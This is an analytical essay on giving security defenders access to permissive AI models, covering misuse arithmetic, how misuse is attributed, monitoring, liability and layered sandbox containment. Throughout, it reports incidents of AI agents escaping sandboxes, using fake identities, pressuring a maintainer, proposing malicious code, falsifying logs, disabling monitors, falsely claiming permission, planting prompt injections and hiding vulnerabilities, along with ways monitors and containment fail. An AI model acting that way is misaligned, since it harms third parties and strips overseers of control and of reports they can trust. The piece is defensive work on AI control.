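Suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful an average of once in every million sessions, and customers run five million sessions. The expected number of attempts is five. If filters and other safeguards hold each attempt's chance of success to 1%, the expected number of successes is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. If removing the filters raises that chance to 20%, the expected number is 5 × 0.2 = 1. If attempts occur independently, the chance of at least one success rises from about 5% to about 63%, even though the model attempts harm no more often than before.

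A developer could try to make up for the missing filters by improving the model, but to bring the expected number of successes back to 0.05, it would have to cut the attempt rate to one in 20 million sessions. Confirming a rate that low would be very hard. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 60 million sessions without an attempt, three for every 20 million-session interval expected between attempts, and all of them would have to be realistic and carefully reviewed. Safeguards that lower an attempt's chance of success are easier to test, because testers can stage as many attempts as they like.

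The example makes cyber-permissive access look worse than it is in one respect, because only approved customers lose the filters. If those customers run 1% of the five million sessions, their 50,000 sessions would produce 0.05 expected attempts and 0.01 expected successes. The other 99% of sessions would produce about 0.05 expected successes. Approved customers would then account for about a sixth of the expected successes with 1% of the sessions.

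The example still assumes that a model attempts misuse at the same rate everywhere. The rate could easily be higher in security work, where the model has more opportunities for misuse and may have noticed that fewer filters are in place. The example also counts every success equally, although a success on a power grid would be far worse than one on a test server.

### The cost of withholding access

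Keeping these models from defenders also causes harm, which became easier to see in autumn 2026. In September, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen software makers release patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Officials had still not observed more exploitation by then. Three weeks later, the NCSC said there had been "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

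The attackers did not need approval from OpenAI or Anthropic. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that they combined freely available hacking tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. AISI has found that open-weight models trail the leading models in cyber skills by less than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, though it doesn't know whether they will match the leading models' most recent jumps. Refusing defenders access would therefore leave many attackers as well equipped as before. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result.

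There is good evidence that AI helps defenders find and fix flaws. Horne said that large software companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Horne credited AI with speeding up both discovery and repair. Maintainers of widely used software would lose the most if AI developers withheld their best models.

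For most other organisations, the NCSC's evidence suggests that good security practice matters more than a model that can write new exploits. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in the autumn attacks were new, and that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. A company that hasn't installed last year's patches would gain little from such a model. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might not last.

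Defenders can also do more without special access than they could in the spring, because Anthropic now lets all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. Its classifiers still block some harmless work, which the company accepts in exchange for a wider safety margin. But special access now matters mainly for building exploits and attacking running systems, the same tasks in which a misbehaving model could do the most damage.

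David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. More permissive models alone would not fix that. A criminal loses very little if an agent gets into the wrong company's systems, but a hospital whose agent does the same may have broken the law and put patients at risk. The hospital therefore has to supervise the agent closely or keep it away from live systems, and both slow the defence down. Giving every defender access to a model they could not trust would leave them at this disadvantage.

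The case for access is therefore strongest for finding and fixing software flaws, where people can check a proposed patch before anyone installs it, and weakest for unsupervised work on live systems, where all five premises apply most directly. A developer can act on both arguments by giving a software maintainer a model that rarely refuses requests, without also letting that model use a hospital's passwords unsupervised.

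## Telling model-initiated misuse from user-initiated misuse

Misuse is model-initiated when the model itself chose the harmful action, outside its instructions, and user-initiated when a person asked for the action or steered the model into it. An agent might break into a supplier's payroll server because a criminal gave it the address and claimed to own the machine, or because it strayed from an honest customer's request to test a web shop. The commands and the damage could be the same in both cases.

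The two kinds of misuse need different responses. If a criminal customer initiated the misuse, the developer can stop it by closing the account. If the model initiated it while working for an honest customer, closing that customer's account would leave the cause in place, because other customers use the same model. A developer that wrongly blames its model will look for a fault in training while the criminal continues.

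### What each check can see

When the model initiates the misuse, the customer can pass every check on approved customers. Their identity may be genuine, their record clean, and their request, such as "test our web shop", innocent. The sign of misuse is a gap between what the customer authorised and what the agent did, so a reviewer needs to know both.

Looking for a gap between an agent's instructions and its actions works badly against criminals. If a criminal describes a victim's network as their own, the agent can attack it while staying within its instructions. To check the criminal's claim, the reviewer would need evidence from outside the session, such as a signed agreement from the network's owner.

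AISI made a similar distinction after its July incident, writing that harm may come from agents that have privileged access and exceed their authorised scope, as well as from people who deliberately misuse public models. Anthropic has separate tools for these two risks. It built its cyber classifiers to stop users from harming others with Claude. Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews an agent's proposed actions before they run, is meant to stop harmful actions that the user may not have wanted.

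In practice the division is less clear. In September, Anthropic tested its safeguards on the recorded sessions from its three main incidents. The cyber classifiers would have blocked all three within the first few thousand words, because the instructions described an offensive exercise. When Anthropic showed the classifiers only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each session, including many before the model had reached the internet.

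So the classifiers would have stopped the attacks only by blocking the whole exercise. They can detect hacking, but not whether a customer has authorised it. Blocking all hacking has little effect on members of the public, but a penetration tester could hardly work with such a filter on. Anthropic leaves both the classifiers and auto mode out of its cybersecurity tests because they flag too much.

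Auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents. It mostly failed to block the internal research model, possibly because that session looked unusually like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic's new live blocking monitors, which stop an action before it runs, caught the behaviour reliably. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch new kinds of misconduct, because Anthropic built them after the incidents and with such cases in mind. A separate monitor that relied partly on the model's written reasoning would have missed one incident.

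Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to tell their monitors the scope of each exercise. This seems the most useful change for approved security work, because a monitor needs the list of servers in scope to distinguish a routine scan from a suspicious one.

### How the incidents came to light

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious change it had proposed on GitHub, and ended every run within an hour of the alert. The agents had already been misbehaving since 25 July. The data's unusual route set off the alert, rather than the fake identities or the pressure on a maintainer, which AISI considered far more serious.

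AISI was somewhat lucky, but network traffic has an advantage as evidence because a model can't explain it away in its reasoning. Checking identities or requests would have found nothing, because the person running the exercise was an AISI employee doing an ordinary job.

Anthropic's incidents took longer to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and used an initial scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude reviewed those and found all four incidents.

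The fourth incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic could find it only because it had kept the transcript. The four incidents involved only seven runs, or about one in every 1.3 million transcripts that Claude reviewed. The initial scan looked for internet access, not misconduct, so selecting a transcript was usually not a false accusation, but someone or something still had to check it.

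### Mostly false alarms

Even a good monitor can be hard to use when model-initiated misuse is rare. Suppose customers run ten million sessions, and ten of them involve model-initiated misuse. A monitor catches 90% of the misuse and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other sessions. It will raise about 10,000 alarms, nine of them real. At 15 minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 2,500 hours.

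If a share *p* of sessions involves misuse, and the monitor catches a share *d* of it with a false-alarm rate of *f*, the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When misuse is this rare, that share depends almost entirely on *f*. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add only one real alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

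A second check can reduce the alarms to a number that a person could read carefully. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real alarms, about 100 false alarms and eight real ones remain. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If the second is a similar model reading the same transcript, whatever misled the first may well mislead it too.

The assumed 0.1% is probably optimistic for offensive security work, where much authorised activity looks like an attack. Reviewers who see thousands of false alarms may also start dismissing real ones. Anthropic reported a similar problem in its training, where human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed tasks as false positives and left the tasks in use.

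The example also leaves out user-initiated misuse. Suppose another 100 sessions involved it, and the monitor caught 90 of them. Investigators would then have 99 real cases, 90 initiated by users and 9 by the model. An investigator who blamed the user every time would be right in 90 of the 99 cases but would never discover a fault in the model.

### Cases where the source is unclear

To avoid always blaming the user, an investigator would want the user's original instruction, the scope the customer had agreed to, a full list of the agent's actions, and a log that the agent could not alter.

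Suppose a bank manager tells an agent to "test everything connected to our payment system", and the agent attacks a server owned by the company that processes the bank's card payments. The instruction literally covers that server. If the bank had agreed a written scope that listed only its own machines, and the agent had seen the list, then the agent went outside the agreed scope. If there was no list, the manager gave a careless instruction and the agent guessed badly, which fits neither model-initiated nor user-initiated misuse well.

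The agent's own account can't replace the missing list. When Anthropic asked the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 whether it had permission to test the outside machines it had attacked, its answer was yes every time. An approval typed mid-session is also weak evidence unless the log records what the manager had seen before giving it.

People who set a model an impossible task, as AISI's staff did by mistake in some runs, share the blame for what follows. But they didn't ask for an attack on a stranger, so it still seems right to call the attack model-initiated. An honest customer could make the same mistake by asking the model to test a server that is switched off.

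Investigators can't tell from the prompt alone whether the user or the model initiated the misuse, because the prompt may describe the environment wrongly, as it did when Anthropic's models read that they had no internet access. Investigators would also need to know whether the target was running, which connections were open and whether the agent had a working way to stop. They would need a record of failed attempts too, because Opus 4.6's attempts to abort its task count in its favour and might not have appeared in a log of only completed actions. If the set-up were preserved, investigators could also fix the fault and rerun the session to see whether the model still strayed.

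Sometimes a third party initiates the misuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a code file, and the agent obeys them. The third party may be another agent, as when Mythos 5 tried to plant such instructions.

A prompt-injected agent would look like a scheming one in a list of its actions, since both suddenly do something nobody asked for. To tell them apart, investigators need a record of everything the agent read, including where each piece came from and when. They could then remove the suspicious text and rerun the session. If the attack disappears, the text probably contributed to it. But a model with a habit of motivated reasoning might treat an innocent comment in a file as permission, and removing the comment would stop that attack too, so investigators also have to read the text and judge whether it was an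 instruction.

The last case is a user who falsely blames the model. A dishonest tester could attack a competitor, then tell the client that the agent had acted on its own. After the incidents of 2026, this is a believable excuse. The tester's own copy of the session can't settle who was responsible, because the tester could have edited it. The developer's record of what the tester originally typed, along with the account's history, would be much better evidence.

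Reruns could help here as well. Suppose they show that the model strays in one session in a thousand with a customer's tools and files. If that customer reports three such accidents in 30 sessions, the chance of this happening is about four in a million, assuming the sessions are independent. They wouldn't be independent if the agents shared notes. Reruns are weaker evidence against a scheming model, which might recognise the rerun as a test and behave well. A clean result would then wrongly count against an honest customer.

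All of this depends on the log being accurate, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of their logs during the Hugging Face incident. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California has also cited an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Investigators should therefore prefer a log written by a system the agent cannot access, and compare it with a second record kept by someone else. If the developer's record of the agent's commands and the customer's record of network traffic disagree, at least one is incomplete or false.

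### Logs and customers' privacy

Defenders have good reasons not to want anyone to keep these logs. A security session may contain passwords, a client's personal data and detailed descriptions of unfixed flaws. A developer that stored thousands of such sessions would be an attractive target. Some business customers therefore ask for zero data retention, under which a provider processes their data and immediately discards it (Willing, 2026, *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*).

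When OpenAI launched GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, it said more permissive access might come with limits for customers who used zero data retention. TechRound reported that the same applied to developers who reached OpenAI's models through other companies' platforms, where the company has less visibility. By late November, OpenAI was offering some models from both Daybreak tiers through Amazon Bedrock. Investigators looking into a Bedrock session might have to collect evidence from the customer, Amazon and OpenAI.

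Approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention. A customer who uses zero data retention in a GPT‑6 Cyber project must also set up Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August. It lets OpenAI monitor for risky activity while supporting zero data retention.

That may be a reasonable compromise for stopping an attack in progress, but it helps less with attribution. A monitor can detect only what its designers thought to look for, and if OpenAI keeps no records, it can't go back and check for something else, as Anthropic did in August. The customer would then hold the only full record and would have a stake in any dispute. The customer could instead keep an encrypted log with an outside firm, which would open it only after an incident. This would cost money and add another place where the data could leak, but the developer wouldn't have to store every client's secrets.

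Some of Daybreak's other terms make attribution easier. OpenAI requires approved organisations to use this access only for internal work, so in the standard programme a customer's own clients can't be the source of a request. The reduced refusals are off by default, and someone has to enable them for the request. If OpenAI records when this happens, investigators should be able to tell whether a person deliberately enabled them before the agent misbehaved.

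### Who is liable

OpenAI makes customers responsible for keeping their use within the approved scope. The cyber abuse it prohibits includes activity "in excess of granted authorization". Read literally, these terms could put an honest customer in breach because of something the agent decided to do. OpenAI might never enforce them that way, but a customer would have to show where the decision came from, and OpenAI might hold the best evidence.

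The clearest legal test so far does not involve a customer. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Boone reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The complaint calls this a public nuisance and says that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards.

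OpenAI trained the agents, set the task and ran the test, so it can't say that an outside user steered them. The claims also concern what the company knew and promised, so the state may not need to prove that any model was scheming. Responsibility for a similar attack from inside a security firm would be harder to assign, because the developer would blame the customer's tools and instructions while the customer would blame the model. A plaintiff might then use a published figure, such as the share of runs in which GPT‑5.6‑Cyber went out of scope in OpenAI's own test, to argue that the developer could have foreseen the harm. It would be unfortunate if that discouraged developers from publishing such figures, since customers need them.

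Attribution can also determine whether a developer has to treat an event as a safety incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, with laws in California and New York. The state laws define a critical safety incident to include a model using deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. The federal draft leaves this out. A developer that blamed a user for a model's deception could therefore miss an incident that the state laws cover.

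The most ambitious of several congressional proposals for assigning liability is in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Developers' liability would depend heavily on how a final law defined "unintended". A developer could argue that somebody had intended an attack if a user had secretly steered the agent into it, or that the agent had followed its instructions if the user had merely been vague.

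*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by some senators to go further, with civil and criminal liability for the users of advanced models as well as their makers. Criminal liability usually depends on what a person knew or intended, so if a penetration tester's agent attacked a stranger, the tester's guilt could depend on whether the tester or the model initiated the attack.

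*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes applying the American law on ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives, to advanced AI. Anyone who carries on such an activity generally pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. A victim like Hugging Face would then not have to prove negligence, but a court would still have to decide who was carrying on the activity. If that included the customer, a hospital might reasonably refuse to let an agent test its network.

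Europe has a gap here too, because the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about what the withdrawal left uncovered. The difficulties include dividing responsibility among the companies that build, supply and use a system. The summer's incidents also raised the question of who is responsible for harm done during testing, before the product goes on sale.

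A developer facing liability for its model's own choices would have a reason to conclude that the user was at fault, and it would often control the logs that could prove otherwise. California's suit against OpenAI is partly about such records. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state alleges OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

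## Sandboxes and other limits that do not rely on the model

Limits on what an agent can reach work before an attack, while logs and lawsuits help only afterward. These limits work the same way whether a criminal, a careless customer or the model itself chose the target.

AI control means designing safeguards to hold even if the model is working against them, while alignment aims to make the model want to behave. A pharmacy does both with its staff. It tries to hire honest people, and it also locks up the morphine and counts it every night. It can do this without knowing which employee, if any, is a thief, and a security firm can likewise limit an agent's access without settling whether the model is scheming.

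Alignment makes a model less likely to attempt something harmful, and control makes it less likely to succeed if it tries. AISI concluded from its July incident that good containment should not depend on "the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

### One authorised test, layer by layer

Suppose an insurance company wants to know whether an intruder who got into its claims website could reach customers' medical records. Its security team gives an agent running on a model that rarely refuses requests a week to find out.

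The model runs on its developer's servers, but the commands it issues need a machine to run on. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the AI Security Institute, describes software that runs them in a sandbox. The insurer uses a disposable virtual machine as its sandbox. If the agent deletes the wrong folder or installs something harmful, the damage should stay on that machine.

The team also builds a copy of the claims system, filled with invented customers, for the agent to attack. When AISI had several leading models look for weaknesses in its own systems, it used a copy with exactly the same defences and detection systems. Every model found something worth fixing, and one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. Using a copy let AISI discover this without putting its live systems at risk.

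Running the agent on an isolated machine limits it very little if that machine can still connect to everything else. The insurer's firewall therefore lets the agent's machine contact only the copied system and the model's developer. If the agent finds a supplier's address in a file and tries to attack it, the connection fails, whether the agent misread the file or knew whose server it was. The agent must not have the firewall's password, because the limit would then depend on the model not changing the firewall's rules.

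The agent needs an account on the claims system. The team gives it an ordinary claims handler's permissions, on the copy only, with a password that expires each evening. If the agent leaves the password in a shared folder, another agent that finds it the next morning can't use it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the agency wrote with its counterparts in Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warns against checking an agent's permissions only once, when it starts. A permission that was right on Monday could then still work on Friday, after the team had meant to withdraw it.

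The prompt also states the scope, but the team doesn't rely on the agent to remember it. When Anthropic reran the Python registry incident, a scope reminder stopped Mythos 5 much less often after a few more turns. A firewall rule doesn't weaken over time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, also cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

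Some harmful actions break no network rule and use a valid password. For example, the agent might flood the copied website until it crashes, even though the scope forbids this. A monitor can check each proposed action against the scope and block violations before they run. Such monitors commonly read the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This trend and the false alarms that offensive work produces are good reasons not to make the monitor the only barrier.

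By Thursday the agent has found a route to the records in the copy, and the team wants to know whether it works on the live site. A mistake there could affect real customers, so a person has to approve each step that the team couldn't undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, but the team has to choose those actions sparingly. If the agent takes 2,000 actions over the week, requiring approval for 1% of them produces 20 requests, while requiring it for 30% produces 600, or one every four minutes of a five-day working week. At that rate the reviewer will soon approve requests without reading them.

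Finally, the agent needs a way to stop and alert someone when its target is offline or it has reached a stranger's system. Unlike the other layers, this one depends on the model's cooperation, so a scheming model wouldn't use it, but Anthropic's incidents suggest that a merely stubborn one often would. The team also needs its own off switch, and the Australian agency advises testing the switch before relying on it.

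### Why the layers have to fail separately

Suppose three of these layers each miss 10% of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one attempt in a thousand. If a shared fault also disables all three at once in 2% of cases, the share that gets through rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, roughly twenty times higher.

Shared faults are easy to create. If someone at the insurer mistakenly adds a supplier's address to the list of permitted targets, and the firewall, the monitor and the prompt all use that list, every layer will allow an attack on the supplier. Having a second person check the list against ownership records may help more than adding a fourth layer that uses the same list.

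None of these layers makes an agent report what it has found. The Australian agency and its partners list concealing vulnerabilities among the deceptive behaviours that organisations should expect from agents, and an agent can do that even inside a perfectly sealed sandbox. To detect this, the insurer would need another tool or a human tester to examine the same system independently. A second examination costs more than a firewall rule and would reveal only the concealed vulnerabilities that the second examiner could find.

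### Three ways onto the internet

Containment failed differently at Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI, and so a different layer would have mattered most in each case.

| Where it failed | How the agents reached the internet | What would have mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests at Irregular | A misconfiguration had left it open | Checking the sandbox before each run |
| AISI's July test | AISI had opened it on purpose | Network rules that let agents download tools but not contact people |
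| OpenAI's ExploitGym test | Agents exploited an unknown software flaw | A second barrier, and staff who stopped the test after the first alert |

In Anthropic's case, the environment was misconfigured, so the models could reach the internet without breaking through any barrier. A tester could have found the fault in a minute by trying to open an outside website from inside the environment. Anthropic says it had been relying largely on the configuration, so nothing else stopped the models when it was wrong.

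The same check would have found nothing wrong at AISI, where staff intended the connection to be open. The agents needed to download tools, but they did not need to open accounts or email strangers. Some network restrictions did hinder Mythos 5 on GitHub, and it got around them by using the anonymity network that eventually set off the alarm. Blocking a few things while leaving the rest open is weak protection against an agent that looks for alternatives. If AISI had allowed only a short list of connections, Mythos 5 could not have reached the anonymity network either. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

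OpenAI gave its agents a private store of software so that they could install tools without going online, but the agents got out through that store. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's July notice, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted. Because the flaw was unknown, it could not have been patched in advance. A separate rule limiting which addresses the store could contact might have held even after the agents had taken it over. Giving each agent its own store would also have made it much harder for them to run a message board.

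OpenAI at least had a warning, but its staff let the test continue. An alarm limits an agent only if someone has the authority to stop the work and is expected to do so. In all three cases, a monitor that halted the run at the first unexpected connection or unauthorized contact would probably have prevented the worst of what followed. Live monitoring is therefore the most broadly useful of the missing layers, but it doesn't replace the others.

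### What the organisations changed

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its internal ones, while it added safeguards. A new classifier monitors for models that aggressively probe their environment, try to escape it or unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags this behavior, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to more strongly isolated environments and had unreleased models look for ways to escape them.

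It then searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. The monitor it added to these environments needed a different design, because a model that is penalised whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor instead of the misconduct. Anthropic says it modified the classifier to avoid encouraging this. Careless use of a control measure can therefore damage alignment, and a model that had learned to evade monitors in training would be particularly bad to give to defenders.

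Organisations that test unreleased Anthropic models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to commit to certain practices. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model's own service, and the keys to that service must be stored outside the environment. Testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. They should also confirm that each challenge has a solution. A monitor has to watch the model's thinking, actions and network traffic, and end the exercise if the model goes out of scope.

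These practices address nearly everything that went wrong at Irregular. But Anthropic wrote them for evaluations, and at the end of August it was still developing companion practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. Those partners may be working on systems that people depend on, where a lapse would matter more than in a test.

AISI promised three changes in August: tighter network controls, live monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations. It now requires staff to justify internet access, which is no longer the default in any test. On 1 October, AISI reported that it had made all three changes with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations. It describes this as the first phase of the work. The pause lasted about two months at a government institute whose main job is testing models, which gives some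 idea of how much retrofitting these controls can disrupt work.

### What governments advise

In May, the five countries' agencies advised organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice is in tension with Anthropic's highest tier, which is meant for approved defenders doing risky, sensitive work such as penetration testing of a power grid. The company reviews applications for that tier with the US government, two of whose agencies helped write the guidance.

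The Australian agency's July notice, published three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, is somewhat more favourable to agents. It calls them a potentially powerful "force multiplier" for defenders, and recommends starting with lower-risk uses and adding autonomy only as confidence grows. That is sensible advice, but a security team might reasonably expand an agent's permissions after a year of good behaviour, and a scheming model would behave well for that year in order to obtain them. A safer rule would tie each new permission to evidence about the safeguards, such as a successful shutdown drill, as well as to the agent's record.

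The agency's November guidance covers tests in which organisations reduce or disable a model's safeguards, including tests of agents they plan to use in cyber defence. It advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It does not cover agents running on live systems, and the agency refers readers to the May guidance for those.

All of this is advice. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks. The institute wants to help establish better practices, which could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

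### What isolation costs

An attacker would have internet access, so a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. A model may also find it easier to recognise such a test as a test. AISI hopes that finer network controls will keep most of the realism, but some loss seems unavoidable.

Defenders face a similar drawback. The insurer's copy of its claims system will lack some things that an intruder could use, such as an old server that was left out because everyone had forgotten it, or a connection that a supplier set up years ago. A test that finds no weaknesses in the copy might then reassure the insurer even though its real network is open to attack.

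These limits hinder some jobs more than others. An agent that reads source code for flaws needs only the code and a place to run it, so the team can cut the agent off from the network and lose very little. An agent that tests a web application can usually work on a copy, if the organisation can afford to build one. Responding to a break-in is the hardest case, because the intruder is on the live network and there is no time to copy it. An agent that had to ask permission before disconnecting each infected computer might be too slow to help.

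Even in an emergency, the team can give an agent broader permission to read than to act. Without approval, the agent could read logs from the whole network but disconnect only staff laptops. Disconnecting a laptop by mistake wastes someone's afternoon but is easy to reverse, whereas disconnecting the machines that run a hospital's operating theatres could endanger patients. The team would have to set these limits before a break-in, when it has time to think about which mistakes it can tolerate.

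Organisations will be tempted to loosen the limits whenever they get in the way. In the May guidance, an invented company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent gains all of its permissions and can approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Broad access allows this harm without any model being misaligned, which is a reason to keep access narrow even if one thinks scheming very unlikely.

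### Whether ordinary security will be enough

The argument for ordinary security practice is that it would have prevented most of the 2026 incidents. Two of the three containment failures could be fixed without technical ingenuity. AISI found no agent that tried to break out of its sandbox, and the worst attack in that case failed because a maintainer reviewed the code. The five agencies argue that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" and organisations should protect them with proven methods, such as least privilege and overlapping defences, instead of inventing a separate discipline.

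Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, told Axios that focusing solely on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because in six months agents will be much more capable and, if they still have the same motives, will look hard for holes in even hardened sandboxes. Cotra wants uniformly enforced minimum standards so that developers stop producing models that are motivated to cheat.

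An experiment by Anthropic supports Cotra's point about motives. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations that drew on the summer's incidents, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. A sandbox that easily holds one model may therefore face far more determined attempts to escape from another model of similar ability.

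The OpenAI incident also weakens the claim that proven methods are enough. Those methods usually rely on the assumption that attackers who can exploit a flaw unknown to defenders are rare and outside the organization. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest cyber range in every run, would be inside from the start. The agencies acknowledge that rules designed for human staff do not always carry over to agents, and that agents may bypass their instructions to reach a goal.

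Still, Cotra's objection is to relying on containment alone, and containment can be worth using while better training is developed, even if it eventually fails. The owner of a sandbox has advantages over an agent inside it. The owner knows the layout, can fix a hole once somebody finds it, and can disconnect the machine. Stronger models also help the owner find holes first, and Anthropic and OpenAI now use them for this. However, that search relies on the model to report what it finds. A scheming model could report most of the holes and hide one, so it would be wise to have people and an unrelated model search as well.

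Ordinary practice is also harder than it sounds. In the spring, before any of these incidents came to light, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Anthropic says this effort still missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. A regional hospital with two security staff is unlikely to do better on its own. If developers want such customers to use their most permissive models safely, they will probably have to supply the sandbox too, with network access off until someone turns it on.
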